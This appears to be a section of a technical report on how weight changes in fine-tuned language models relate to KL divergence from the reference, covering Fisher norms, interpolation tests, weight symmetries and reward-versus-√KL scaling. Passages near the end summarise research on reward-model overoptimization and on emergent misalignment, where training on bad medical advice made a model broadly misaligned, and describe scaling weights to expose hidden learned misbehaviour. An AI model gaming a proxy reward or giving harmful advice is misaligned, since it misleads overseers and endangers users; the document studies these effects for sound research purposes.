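Only the two stable combinations pull the policy back with about the right strength. With k1 in the loss, the average pull is exactly zero at any β, because the score averages to zero. GRPO puts k3 in the loss, which at each token gives the gradient of the KL with the reference first. This is almost the same as the intended gradient when the policy is near the reference. It is worth checking which combination the code used before asking whether a penalty limited how far the weights moved.

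### Measuring the weight change

The overall L2 norm of Δ can hide where the change happened. A model's largest matrices dominate it, so a small matrix could change completely without affecting the total much. Dividing the norm of each matrix's change by the norm of the original matrix, ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖, avoids this. (For a single matrix, the L2 norm of the entries is also called the Frobenius norm.)

The spectral norm of ΔW is the largest factor by which ΔW can stretch an input vector. It can differ between changes that have the same L2 norm. If ΔW is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of random noise, its spectral norm is about 1/32 of its L2 norm. If ΔW has rank one, meaning that it responds to a single input direction, the two norms are equal. A rank-one change can therefore shift the layer's output about 32 times as much as random noise with the same L2 norm, when each is given its own worst-case input.

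Zhu and colleagues also compare the singular values of W before and after training. These are the factors by which a matrix stretches its principal directions, and none of them can change by more than the spectral norm of ΔW. The comparison gives only a lower limit on weight movement, because rotating a matrix can change nearly every entry while leaving its singular values the same.

The share of weights that changed is hard to measure in bfloat16 because no fixed tolerance suits both large and small weights. The format keeps only seven bits after the leading digit, so the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number. The gap is 8 for values between 1,024 and 2,048 but about 0.0000000075 for values near 0.000001. Zhu and colleagues note that with a tolerance of 0.00001, a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 counts as unchanged, even though it has moved by more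 than 100 representable steps. The same tolerance can also register a change that bfloat16 cannot represent, if the numbers being compared are held at higher precision. For example, 1024.001 and 1024.002 count as different, although bfloat16 stores both as 1024.

The small-weight error affects real models. For weights below about 0.002 in magnitude, one bfloat16 step is smaller than 0.00001, so the fixed rule can miss a one-step change. In a matrix of normally distributed weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, about 8% of the weights are that small.

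Zhu and colleagues instead count a weight as unchanged if

|ŵ − w| ≤ 10⁻³ · max(|w|, |ŵ|)

where w and ŵ are its values before and after training. Two different bfloat16 numbers always differ by more than 0.39% of the larger one, so only identical numbers pass. For checkpoints already in bfloat16, the rule is the same as testing for exact equality. If either checkpoint is in a finer format, convert it to bfloat16 first.

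An unchanged stored weight may still have moved during training. Zhu and colleagues' training software keeps its running totals in 32-bit precision, and their learning rate was 0.000001, which is roughly how far Adam moves a weight in one step. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00006 before its bfloat16 value changes, or about 60 steps in the same direction. Δ and the KL should therefore come from the same copy of the weights, either both from the 32-bit copy or both from the bfloat16 one. The share of changed weights is also no substitute for a distance, since it ignores how far each weight moved. (RL checkpoints tend to have many more unchanged weights than SFT checkpoints.)

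### Computing the Fisher norm without the Fisher matrix

For a 7-billion-parameter model, F has 49 billion billion entries, but the test needs only ΔᵀFΔ. At each position, the logit change u = JΔ has a variance across tokens drawn from p, the reference's next-token distribution. ΔᵀFΔ is the average of this variance over positions.

The vector u is a Jacobian-vector product, which forward-mode automatic differentiation computes directly. This method is available in the main machine-learning libraries. It runs the reference model on a text and carries the effect of Δ through each layer alongside the normal activations. This gives u at every position and takes a small multiple of the compute of an ordinary forward pass. One can also run the model at θ_ref and at θ_ref + εΔ for a small ε, subtract the logits and divide by ε. This requires 32-bit precision, because rounding in bfloat16 would lose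 most of such a small change to the weights.

Suppose that at one position three tokens have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their logits change by 0.1, −0.2 and 0.3. Weighted by probability, the mean change is 0.06 and the mean squared change is 0.024, so the variance is 0.024 − 0.06² = 0.0204. The predicted KL is half the variance, or 0.0102 nats. If the logits change by exactly these amounts, the true KL is 0.0095 nats with the trained policy first and 0.0099 nats with the reference first. Averaging the variance over all positions gives ΔᵀFΔ, whose square root is the Fisher norm.

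If the prediction misses, Felicio applies the same half-variance formula to the actual logit change, found by running both models, to help explain why. If this result matches the measured KL but the one using JΔ does not, the logits are changing nonlinearly with the weights. If neither matches, the logits have changed too much for the quadratic formula to be accurate.

### Interpolating between the checkpoints

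The interpolation test measures the KL from the reference for models with weights θ_ref + αΔ, where α is 1, ½, ¼ and so on. In the quadratic regime the KL is proportional to α², so halving α divides it by four. If the trained model's KL is 0.080 nats per token, the KL should be 0.020 at α = ½ and 0.005 at α = ¼.

The two-weight model from the previous section, whose logit is the product of its weights, shows what happens at the edge of this regime. The full change takes the weights from (1, 1) to (1, 1.8).

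| α | KL (nats) | KL divided by KL at half this α |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0468 | 3.41 |
| 1/2 | 0.0137 | 3.72 |
| 1/4 | 0.0037 | 3.87 |
| 1/8 | 0.00095 | 3.94 |

The ratio approaches four as the change shrinks. At α = 1, the ratio is 3.41 and the Fisher formula predicts 0.0629 nats, 34% above the measured KL.

The smallest step also gives a second estimate of the Fisher norm that needs no differentiation. Dividing 0.00095 by (1/8)² gives 0.061, close to the formula's 0.0629. If this estimate and the Jacobian-vector product disagree in a real model, one of the calculations probably has an error.

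Interpolating between two models' weights can also reveal output changes that don't show up when comparing only the two models. The models at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) have identical outputs, but the model halfway between them has a KL of 0.172 nats from both. It is therefore useful to measure the KL at the midpoint before merging two checkpoints by averaging their weights.

The interpolated weights also need 32-bit precision. If training moved a bfloat16 weight to the next representable value, half that change would land midway between the two values. Rounding would apply the full change to some of these weights and none to others, so the test would compare different subsets of the changes instead of scaled-down versions of all of them.

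### How well the formula predicts random noise

Felicio measured how well the formula predicts KL across a range of sizes, using random noise. The study's main subject is compression, which changes a model's weights to save memory. It covers 802 altered copies of 19 open models, which have 1 to 72 billion parameters and come from the Gemma, Qwen, Mistral, Phi, OLMo and Llama families. The copies were produced by nine kinds of change, including rounding, pruning, removing layers and adding noise. Felicio compared each copy's predictions with the original's at every position in the same texts, which include mathematics problems, exam questions and encyclopaedia articles. The KL takes the original model as its first argument and is averaged over tokens.

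To test the formula, Felicio added independent Gaussian noise to the weights in increasing amounts, which the paper calls a noise ladder. If the noise on each weight has standard deviation σ, the average of ΔᵀFΔ is σ² times the trace of F, so the predicted KL is ½σ² tr F.

Between 0.001 and 0.05 nats per token, a range that included 126 noisy copies across 15 combinations of model and text, the median ratio of measured to predicted KL was 0.986, and no case was more than 11% off. Below 0.25 nats, the error was at most 15%. Beyond 2 nats, the measured KL was 1.40 times the prediction.

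Felicio does not explain how the study obtained tr F. If tr F came from the KL at the lowest noise levels, the ratios confirm that the KL grows with the square of the noise, but they are weaker evidence that an independently computed F predicts the size of the KL correctly.

For scale, rounding the weights to 8 bits gave a median KL of 0.0009 nats, rounding to 4 bits gave 0.108, and rounding to 3 bits gave 0.340. With 2 bits it was 8 to 18 nats. A typical 4-bit model is therefore within the range where the formula was at most 15% off for noise, but a typical 3-bit model is not.

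Each bit removed roughly doubles the rounding error, so the quadratic formula predicts that the KL will roughly quadruple. Going from 8 bits to 4 should therefore multiply the KL by about 256, but the median KL rose by a factor of 120. From 4 bits to 3, it rose by a factor of 3.1. These medians pool different models and texts, so the comparison is rough.

### Does the result carry over to trained updates?

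The noise result supports the formula, but random noise is an easier test than a trained update. The formula's leading error is a cubic term, which changes sign when Δ does. Gaussian noise is equally likely to be Δ or −Δ, so the cubic term averages to zero and the remaining error is of fourth order. A trained update is a single vector, so its cubic term does not have to cancel. The formula could therefore fail at a lower KL than it did for noise.

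Trained updates also favor some directions over others. Zhu and colleagues used the principal weights as a proxy for the steep directions and found that RL updates tend to avoid them, while SFT updates target them. RL also left the singular values and principal directions of the weight matrices nearly unchanged, while SFT changed both much more. Computing ΔᵀFΔ for the actual update accounts for this structure, which the trace of F does not. However, ΔᵀFΔ omits higher-order terms, which can still matter along flat directions.

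Felicio's results offer some evidence in the other direction. Most of the compression methods are not random, yet for a given Fisher norm they disturbed the gap between the two most likely tokens about as much as noise did. Removing whole layers was the clearest exception. These results concern which token ranks first and do not test the KL formula directly. Felicio also warns that fine-tuning "must be checked, not assumed".

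Averaging can also hide a failure. Felicio found that on mathematics problems, most tokens were nearly certain and a few accounted for most of the divergence. An average of 0.05 nats could come from 2% of tokens at 2.5 nats each, a level where the noise test already showed large errors. A simple plot of each token's KL would show whether the divergence is concentrated this way.

A useful control is to add random noise to the reference model's weights, with the same L2 norm in each matrix as the trained update, and measure the resulting KL on the same texts. If the noise gives 0.05 nats and the trained update gives 0.005, and both changes are in the quadratic regime, then training moved the weights in directions with, on average, a tenth of the curvature of random ones. An engineer who estimated the weight distance from the KL by assuming a random direction would then underestimate it by a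 factor of √10, or about 3.2.

### The straight line between reward and √KL

A pattern in RLHF runs could be indirect evidence of small changes. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters against a reward model, and its score was roughly linear in √KL during training. Their β was only 0.001 and the KL typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty typically took less than 0.1 off the reward, and they thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

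In their explanation, the KL grows as the square of the change, as in the Fisher formula. The reward should grow in proportion to the change itself, because the initial policy was not at a maximum of the reward, so the reward should be proportional to √KL. They concluded that the change probably stays small enough for these relations to hold during most of RLHF training.

The argument also works for weights. If training moves the weights a distance t along a fixed direction v, the reward rises by about t·gᵀv, where g is the gradient of the reward, and √KL is about t·√(½vᵀFv). Both are roughly proportional to t, so plotting the reward against √KL gives a roughly straight line.

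The KL values in these runs make this explanation doubtful. At 50 nats, a typical response from the trained policy is about e⁵⁰ times as likely under that policy as under the original, which is a large change in the distribution over responses. Over 500 tokens, the KL averages 0.1 nats per token, so the Fisher formula might still predict it. But the reward depends on the whole response, and the expansion doesn't guarantee that the reward keeps rising linearly.

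Normally distributed rewards produce the same line without any assumption about weights. Suppose the rewards of the reference policy's responses have standard deviation σ. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use a standard inequality to show that for any positive t, a policy with KL K can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2. The best choice of t gives

reward gain ≤ σ√(2K)

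When rewards are normally distributed, the optimal policy for the KL-regularised objective reaches this limit exactly, because it shifts the whole reward distribution upwards without changing its width. With σ = 1, a KL of 2 nats allows a gain of 2, and 8 nats allows a gain of 4. Bai and colleagues guessed that their line might be an upper bound. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proved a √KL bound for any reward whose tails under the reference policy are sub-Gaussian, which roughly means no heavier than a normal distribution's.

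Best-of-n sampling can produce the pattern without changing the weights, so Δ is zero. It draws n responses from the original model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Its KL is log n − (n − 1)/n. If rewards are normal with σ = 1, the average gain is 1.54 for n = 10, 2.51 for n = 100 and 3.24 for n = 1,000. Dividing each gain by √KL gives 1.30, 1.32 and 1.33, so a plot of gain against √KL is nearly a straight line through the origin.

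Later experiments found that the line bends when the reward model is imperfect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained policies against a proxy reward model and scored them with a larger "gold" model that stood in for human judgement. With d = √KL, the gold score in RL runs followed

R = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are fitted constants and this β is not the KL coefficient. The gold score rises and then falls. The proxy score eventually grew roughly in proportion to √KL, though the researchers could not find a satisfactory formula for it. They also note that their formula for RL probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. That is where the small-change argument should work best, so the fit cannot confirm it.

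The same formula also fits methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score, and the formula had half the error of a quadratic fit in KL. Aouad and colleagues found that the gold reward gain also depends on M, the number of human comparisons behind the reward model. The gain grows roughly as the square root of K or log M, whichever is smaller. They used best-of-n and a method that reweights the distribution over responses, and their fits explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

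Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, say that they disprove the √KL scaling. They show that the optimal gain is the penalty coefficient β times the sum of the KL in both directions. This reduces to σ√(2K) for normal rewards, so the two results agree in that case but differ for other reward distributions. In their experiments on summarisation and safety, best-of-n came close to the limit, while the RL algorithms PPO and GRPO fell well below it. So an RL run can add KL without gaining the reward that KL allows, and the slope of its line depends on the algorithm as well as the rewards.

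Gao and colleagues also found that, without a KL penalty, the KL in their RL runs grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. In the quadratic regime, where KL is proportional to the squared distance in weight space, weights moving at a steady speed in a fixed direction would produce this growth. A random walk would make the squared distance, and so the KL, grow only in proportion to the number of steps. But Gao and colleagues did not report weight distances, and a changing speed or curvature could produce the same growth.

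Plotting √KL against ‖Δ‖ for each saved checkpoint is a more direct check. If the weights keep moving in one direction within the quadratic regime, the points lie on a straight line through the origin with slope √(½ΔᵀFΔ)/‖Δ‖. This predicted slope can be computed from any single checkpoint with a Jacobian-vector product. If the line bends, the angle between successive values of Δ shows whether the direction changed, and interpolating to the last checkpoint shows whether the quadratic formula failed.

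## Recognising large weight changes that leave the KL small

A transformer's weights can change a great deal without affecting its outputs. In the extreme case, a function-preserving transformation can move the weights far from where they started while leaving every output the same on every prompt, so the KL is exactly zero. Whether training makes such changes depends mostly on the optimiser.

### Rotations, permutations and rescaling

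The clearest example is inside an attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between token positions. A value matrix W_v converts each token's vector into a shorter one, with 128 entries in many models. The head takes weighted averages of these short vectors across positions, and an output matrix W_o maps the averages back to full length. If the rows of X are the token vectors and A holds the averaging weights, the head's output is

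A X W_v W_oᵀ

Let R be a rotation of the 128-dimensional space, so that RRᵀ = I. Zhu and colleagues replace W_v with W_vR and W_o with W_oR, and R cancels:

A X W_v R Rᵀ W_oᵀ = A X W_v W_oᵀ

The averaging weights in A come from the query and key matrices, which this change does not alter. In many models, several query heads share one value matrix, so the same R must go into the output block of each of those heads. If the value projection has a bias, the bias must be rotated too.

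The outputs stay the same, but the weights move a long way. With a random R, the distance from W_v to W_vR is about 1.41 times ‖W_v‖, about the same as the distance to an unrelated matrix of the same norm. Setting R = −I flips the sign of every entry and gives a distance of 2‖W_v‖, the most that any rotation can produce. Averaging the original model with this flipped copy would set both W_v and W_o to zero and so remove the head, even though the two models have identical outputs.

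Any invertible matrix M cancels in the same way if W_v becomes W_vM and W_o becomes W_o(M⁻¹)ᵀ. Since M has 128² = 16,384 entries that can vary freely, each value matrix contributes 16,384 exactly flat directions. A model with 32 layers and eight value matrices per layer has about 4.2 million of them from this source alone, or 0.06% of 7 billion weights. (The query and key matrices have a similar freedom in principle. Many models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, which rules out most of it.)

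Zhu and colleagues also shuffle whole heads. They reorder the blocks of the query, key and value matrices and reorder the blocks of W_o to match, so each head does the same computation in a different position. The hidden units of an MLP block can also be reordered without changing its output, as long as each unit's incoming and outgoing weights move together. Ten hidden units therefore have about 3.6 million equivalent orderings. Permutations create distant equivalent models, but they do not usually create flat directions because each swap is a discrete jump.

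Rescaling has no limit on distance. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, studied networks of rectifier units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying a rectifier's input by a positive number α multiplies its output by α. The weights of one layer, θ₁, can therefore grow by a factor of α while those of the next, θ₂, shrink by the same factor:

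(θ₁, θ₂) → (αθ₁, θ₂/α)

Most current language models do not use plain rectifiers, but many use gated MLP blocks, which allow the same kind of exact rescaling. Each hidden unit in such a block multiplies a nonlinear "gate" by a linear "up" projection, so scaling the unit's up weights by α and its outgoing weights by 1/α leaves the block's output unchanged.

| Transformation | Gradual? | Weight norm afterwards | Largest distance |
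|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating W_v and W_o | Yes | Same | Twice the norm of the two matrices |
| Permuting heads or hidden units | No | Same | At most twice the norm of the permuted matrices |
| Rescaling paired layers | Yes | Usually different | Unlimited |

Dinh and colleagues used rescaling to criticise the idea that flat minima of the training loss explain why networks generalise. They proved that, in a network with one hidden layer, the region around a minimum where the loss stays within any fixed margin has infinite volume. Their proof uses only the fact that rescaled networks compute the same function, so it also applies to the KL. The set of weights within 0.001 nats of such a network has infinite volume and extends infinitely far.

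They also showed that rescaling changes the curvature. It divides the gradient for θ₁ by α and multiplies the gradient for θ₂ by α, so the curvature for θ₂ grows by a factor of α². The Fisher matrix follows the same rule, which is why one of its entries grew 100-fold between (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) in the two-weight example.

### Equivalent weights get the same score

The KL-regularised objective depends on the weights only through the outputs, so any function-preserving transformation T satisfies

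J(T(θ)) = J(θ)

for every reward function and every β. The nearest rotated, permuted or rescaled copy and the most distant one get exactly the same score.

Raising β does not rule out large weight changes. In the limit of very large β, the best policies are those with zero KL from the reference. These include the reference model with every value and output matrix rotated so that the rotations cancel, which has no penalty at any β. When training stays near the reference weights, the cause must be something other than the objective, such as the starting point, the optimiser, the learning rate or the number of steps.

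A large distance between two public checkpoints is not evidence of a weak KL penalty, because the distance also depends on which of the equivalent weight settings the developer published.

### Gradients have no component along flat directions

Training may be more likely to reach some copies than others, even if their scores are equal. The policy gradient has no component along a direction that is exactly flat on the training prompts, because the score s(y) of every response has no component along it (see the section on the Fisher matrix).

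The penalty's gradient is an average of scores too:

∇KL = E[ log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) · s(y) ]

The KL penalty cannot pull the weights back along a flat direction. This doesn't rely on the quadratic approximation, so it still holds when the policy is far from the reference.

Normalising rewards or clipping probability ratios changes how much each score counts, but the gradient is still a weighted sum of scores. An additional loss can add a component along a flat direction. For example, some RL algorithms train a value function to predict rewards, and its gradient can have such a component if it shares weights with the policy.

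Very small gradient steps left w₁² − w₂² unchanged in the two-weight example, and they do the same for ‖θ₁‖² − ‖θ₂‖² in a pair of rescalable layers. In an attention head with its own value matrix, they keep the whole matrix W_vᵀW_v − W_oᵀW_o constant. Since rescaling by any α other than 1 generally changes these quantities, idealised gradient training cannot turn a model into its rescaled copy.

### How training can still drift along them

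In real training, weight decay, momentum, random batches and finite step sizes break these conservation rules. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) derives equations for how the combinations of weights that would otherwise be conserved change under these conditions. The equations cover 12,751 combinations in VGG-16, an image classifier, and their predictions matched experiments on large networks.

Finite steps have the smallest effect. In the two-weight example, let g be the gradient of the objective with respect to the logit. One plain gradient step with learning rate η gives

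w₁² − w₂² → (w₁² − w₂²)(1 − η²g²)

The step leaves the curve slightly, and the imbalance between the weights shrinks. If ηg is 0.01, the imbalance shrinks by one part in 10,000 per step, or about 10% over 1,000 steps. If ηg is 0.000001, the shrinkage is negligible.

Weight decay multiplies every weight by a number slightly below one at each step, regardless of the gradient. It shrinks large weights by more than small ones in absolute terms, so it moves paired layers along their rescaling direction towards equal norms. It doesn't move weights along a rotation, because rotating a matrix doesn't change its norm. Decay also pulls weights towards zero instead of towards the reference model. At the learning rate that Zhu and colleagues used, AdamW with a decay coefficient of 0.1 would shrink each weight by only about 0.012% over 1,200 updates.

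Adam's rescaling matters more. In the two-weight example, it gave Adam's first step a large component along the flat direction, although the gradient had none. Momentum also adds movement along the flat direction, because it averages gradients from earlier steps, when that direction was slightly different.

Adam's gradient scaling moves the weights along a flat direction only if that direction combines several weights with non-zero gradients, as rotations and rescalings do. If a single weight has no effect on the model's outputs for the training prompts, its gradient is exactly zero and stays zero when Adam divides it by a positive number. Only weight decay moves that weight.

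Zhu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 300 steps with four updates per step, or 1,200 updates. At roughly 0.000001 per update, no weight could move much more than 0.0012, which is 6% of its size if a typical weight is 0.02. A random rotation of W_v would typically change such a weight by 0.028, which would take about 28,000 updates in the same direction. A run like this can drift some way along flat directions, but the size and number of its updates, not the KL, prevent it from reaching a randomly rotated copy of the model.

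Replacing W_v with W_vR rotates one of its two sets of principal directions, but in the models measured, RLVR had hardly rotated either set. This is evidence against large hidden rotations in those models, although it doesn't rule out small ones.

Nearly flat directions probably account for more of the weight change than exactly flat ones, because there are far more of them and the gradient along them is small but not zero. Adam can turn these small gradients into steps of nearly full size, while the KL penalty pulls back only weakly in the same directions.

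### Weight drift in Pythia pretraining

In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) directly measured weights drifting during pretraining while the outputs barely changed. They used the public checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved the weights every 1,000 training steps. The researchers scored each checkpoint of five model sizes, from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on the same 10,000 passages of text, excluding 300 on which the scores jumped erratically.

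They then measured how far each model moved from its state at step 120,000 over the next 10,000 steps. They fitted one power law to the squared weight distance and another to the KL. A random walk would give an exponent of 1.

| Model size | Exponent for squared weight distance | Exponent for KL |
|---|---|---|
| 410M | 1.1 | 0.15 |
| 1B | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| 1.4B | 0.91 | 0.21 |
| 2.8B | 0.90 | 0.26 |
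| 6.9B | 0.92 | 0.33 |

If the squared weight distance grows as time to the power 1 and the KL as time to the power 0.2, a tenfold increase in time multiplies the squared distance by 10 and the KL by only 1.6. The two exponents would be equal if the Fisher formula held and the weights kept moving through the same mixture of steep and flat directions.

The gap was smaller early in training, when the exponents were about 1.2 and 0.8. It also narrowed as the models got larger. The KL exponents are less certain than the weight exponents. Across different starting steps, the power law explained on average 85% to 98% of the variation in the KL data, compared with more than 99% for the weights.

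Kishino and colleagues explain the result by noting that many weight settings give the same outputs, so a path that spreads out through weight space can fold back on itself in output space. They point to permutations of hidden units and the flat directions associated with them. They also report that, along these paths, the change in the outputs grows roughly as the 0.2 power of the weight distance.

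Permutations alone are a weak explanation for gradual drift. A permuted copy is usually far away, and a model moving gradually towards it has to pass through weights that give different outputs. Permutation symmetry produces flat directions only at special points, such as where two hidden units have identical incoming weights. The continuous symmetries and the many nearly flat directions are more plausible explanations.

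A simpler explanation doesn't involve folding. The training loss pulls the weights back in steep directions, so random movement there soon reaches a limit, but it continues in flat directions, where there is no such pull. Suppose the steep directions contribute 0.030 nats to the KL within the first 1,000 steps and then stop, while the flat ones add 0.002 nats per 1,000 steps. The KL is then 0.032 nats after 1,000 steps and 0.050 after 10,000, so the exponent is about 0.19. Over the same period, the squared weight distance can grow tenfold, because it comes mostly from the far more numerous flat directions. A constant measurement error in the KL would flatten its curve in the same way.

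The paper gives substantial caveats and describes its analysis of the causes as preliminary. The 0.2 power applies only to the paths that training took, not to weight changes in general. The checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so they don't capture movement in between, and Pythia is the only model family in this part of the study. The models were trained on next-token prediction, without a reward or a KL penalty, so the results show that the outputs can stay nearly constant while the weights drift, but not that RL fine-tuning produces the same drift.

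### A caution about the KL estimates in the Pythia study

Another result from the same paper suggests that its KL values are not interchangeable with ordinary per-token ones. Kishino and colleagues compressed 50 popular models and found a median KL of 0.44 bits per byte for 8-bit compression and 0.49 for 4-bit. At about four bytes per token, 0.44 bits per byte is roughly 1.2 nats per token. That is more than a thousand times the 8-bit median of 0.0009 nats that Felicio measured in the rounding experiments described earlier.

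Other comparisons also make 0.44 look too high. It is above the paper's median for fine-tuned models (0.40) and nearly four times its figure for Pythia models trained from different random seeds (0.12). *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) counted how often compression changed a model's answers. Every method changed a significant number of answers except one, which stored weights in 8 bits and kept activations (the numbers passed between layers) in 16 bits.

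Part of the difference could come from the compression method. The 8-bit software that Kishino and colleagues used also multiplies matrices in 8 bits, so it rounds activations as well as weights. That would not explain why the 4-bit result is barely higher.

The estimator is a more likely cause. It computes how much the log-probability of each whole passage changed, takes half the variance of these changes across passages, and divides by the average passage length. It does not compare the two models' full probabilities at each token. This calculation resembles the half-variance formula for KL, but that formula requires text sampled from the model, where changes at different positions are uncorrelated on average and their variances add up. In fixed passages from a corpus, the changes can all go in the same direction throughout a passage.

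The effect can be very large. The passages averaged 972 bytes, or about 243 tokens. Suppose compression changes the log-probability of every token in a passage by the same amount, and this amount varies between passages with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats. Half the variance of a single token's change is then 0.005 nats. For a whole passage, the standard deviation is 24.3 nats and half the variance is 295 nats, or 1.2 nats per token. A modest shift that depends on the type of text would therefore be enough to produce the reported value.

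Some evidence supports this explanation. Within the Llama 2 family, 8-bit compression caused almost parallel changes across models, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. Independent rounding noise would not produce such similar changes. The same estimator produced the Pythia exponents, so repeating that analysis with exact per-token KL would be a useful check.

### A KL penalty that led to a larger weight norm

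The Pythia runs had no KL penalty, but an experiment that fine-tuned a model with and without one shows that a penalty can even favour a larger weight change. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on harmful examples from one narrow subject makes it behave badly in general. They fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice in about 60% of its answers to medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions.

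One experiment aimed to train a model that gave bad medical advice but was not misaligned in other ways. When the training data also included good advice on other subjects, the model either became generally misaligned or hardly learned to give bad medical advice. Adding a KL penalty for departing from the original chat model on other subjects produced a narrowly misaligned model. It gave bad medical advice in up to 65% of cases and no misaligned answers to the general test questions.

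The researchers compared the narrow and general solutions in three forms, all applied to layer 24 of a 48-layer model. One was a steering vector, which is added to the layer's activations. The others were rank-1 and rank-32 LoRA adapters, which add the product of two small trainable matrices to a frozen weight matrix. They scaled each solution up and down and recorded the loss on the bad medical advice. The narrow solution typically reached its lowest loss at a larger norm than the general solution in the same form. Even at its best norm, the narrow solution had a higher loss than the general one.

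The general solution had about twice the narrow solution's KL from the chat model, on both medical and general questions. The narrow solution thus had the larger norm but the smaller KL. If both comparisons apply at the same scale and the quadratic formula holds, the average curvature along the narrow solution was less than half that along the general one.

A penalty on outputs can increase the distance the weights move. Suppose moving weight a by one unit shifts the model's medical answers and all its other answers by one unit each, while moving weight b by one unit shifts only the medical answers, by 0.3 units. The shortest move that shifts the medical answers by one unit has length 0.96 and is almost entirely in a. If a strong penalty on the other answers holds a in place, b has to move by 3.33 to produce the same shift.

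The narrow solution was also less stable. Its loss rose faster when the researchers added noise to it. When they removed the KL penalty and continued training, the model became generally misaligned again, so the penalty was still shaping the solution at the end of training.

This evidence bears on whether a KL penalty reduces weight movement, because the solutions came from training with and without the penalty. But it is limited because the training was supervised rather than RL, the penalty covered other subjects rather than the training prompts, and the norms measure only small additions to a single layer. The researchers also compared norms after rescaling the solutions to minimise loss, and these may differ from the norms when training stopped.

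### Signs to look for

When the weight distance is large but the KL is small, an engineer can start by comparing each attention head's product W_vW_oᵀ before and after training, instead of comparing W_v and W_o separately. No rotation or rescaling within the head can change this product. If W_v and W_o have each changed by 30% and their product by 0.1%, nearly all of the movement preserved the head's function. The same applies to LoRA adapters, because two training runs can produce very different pairs of matrices with the same product, and only the product affects the model.

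Aligning the trained weights with the originals removes the part of the distance that comes from symmetries, which don't affect the model's outputs. If W_v′ and W_o′ are the trained matrices, replacing the singular values with ones in the singular value decomposition of W_v′ᵀW_v + W_o′ᵀW_o gives the rotation R that brings W_v′R and W_o′R closest to the originals. Hidden units and heads may need matching too. These steps are unlikely to matter after a short RL run, but software that converts or compresses checkpoints can reorder, rotate or rescale weights. An unexpected distance of around 1.4 times a matrix's norm is a strong sign of such a change.

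In the interpolation test from the previous section, one sign of a large weight change that leaves the KL small is that the KL is higher at the midpoint than at the endpoint. Another is that halving the weight change divides the KL by about 16 instead of four. This happens when the logits have almost no first-order response to the change. Their second-order response grows with the square of the distance, so the KL grows with the fourth power.

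Extending the line beyond the trained model can also help. When Turner and colleagues used too weak a KL penalty, some models showed general misalignment only after the researchers scaled up the trained weights. These models had learned the behaviour, but too weakly for it to show in their answers. Testing θ_ref + αΔ at α = 2 or 4 can reveal such changes. Any weight change will damage a model if scaled up enough, so the test needs random noise of the same norm as a control.

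Measuring the KL on unrelated prompts distinguishes a true symmetry, which gives zero KL on every prompt, from a direction that is flat only on the training data.

A reported KL of exactly zero also needs checking. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested the KL functions in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. For common single-variable distributions, more than 85% of the 32-bit results were off by at least 1% when the true KL was near 0.0000001, and about 30% were negative when it was smaller still. Some pairs of different distributions gave exactly zero. For language models, computing the probabilities from the logits in 64-bit precision avoids much of this error. Comparing the logits directly is a simpler test, because they should differ only by rounding error after a function-preserving change.

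## Recognising small weight changes that move the outputs a lot

A short weight change can produce a large KL if it follows a steep direction, so a small weight distance doesn't guarantee similar outputs.

### Random noise compared with the steepest direction

In the quadratic regime, the KL along the top eigenvector exceeds the average KL of random noise of the same length by a factor of

λmax/λmean = number of weights × top eigenvalue's share of the trace

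In a model with billions of weights, this ratio can be huge even if the top eigenvalue accounts for very little of the trace. The typical Pythia-1B attention head from earlier has 2.1 million weights and a trace of about 0.1. If we assume, for illustration, that the top eigenvalue accounts for 1% of that trace, the ratio is 21,000. Random noise of about a hundredth of each weight's size would produce a KL of 0.000005 nats per position, while an equally long change along the top eigenvector would produce about 0.1 nats. The change along the eigenvector would have to be 145 times shorter to match the noise's KL.

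Steep directions arise partly because the inputs to a layer resemble one another. Suppose a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix receives an input x. Random noise with norm d changes the layer's output by about d‖x‖/64, because most of the noise acts on input directions perpendicular to x. A rank-one change with the same norm, aligned with x, changes the output by d‖x‖. If the later layers respond equally to all output changes of the same size, the KL on that input is 64², or 4,096, times as large as with random noise. The rank-one direction is also steep on average across tokens when most tokens' inputs to the layer have a large component along x.

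### A single weight that can break a model

In the most extreme published example, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set a single weight in an early MLP block of Llama-7B to zero, and the model began to produce gibberish (*The Super Weight in Large Language Models*). For comparison, they kept that weight and zeroed 7,000 of the other largest weights.

| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
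|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Zeroing the super weight | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Zeroing 7,000 other large weights | 69.2% | 6.08 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so zeroing the super weight lowered the average log-probability of the correct token by ln(1,211/5.67), or 5.4 nats. Zeroing the other 7,000 lowered it by 0.07 nats. On text sampled from the original model, these drops would equal KL(original ‖ modified), but on Wikipedia articles they are only a rough guide to it.

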